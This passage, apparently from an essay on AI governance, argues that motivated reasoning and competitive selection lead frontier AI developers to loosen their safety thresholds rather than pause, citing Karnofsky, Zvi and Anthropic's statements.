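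There is considerably more support for motivated reasoning. Developers have mostly kept the rules that were easy to keep and loosened the ones that threatened to stop them, and their policies leave close calls to people with a lot to lose. The best evidence comes from an insider, Karnofsky, who described the pressure to conclude that models fall below Anthropic's higher thresholds. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a counterexample, but it lasted only weeks. Zvi has promised to say publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost, and the same test would be fair for any developer.

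Selection probably also plays a part, since developers that act on doubts about the assumption would tend to drop out of the frontier. This explanation is the hardest to test because no frontier developer holds the opposite belief and could serve as a comparison. Anthropic came close to describing the mechanism when it argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind. If this explanation is right, more honest executives wouldn't solve the problem, because if they acted on greater doubts, their companies would soon lose their influence at the frontier.
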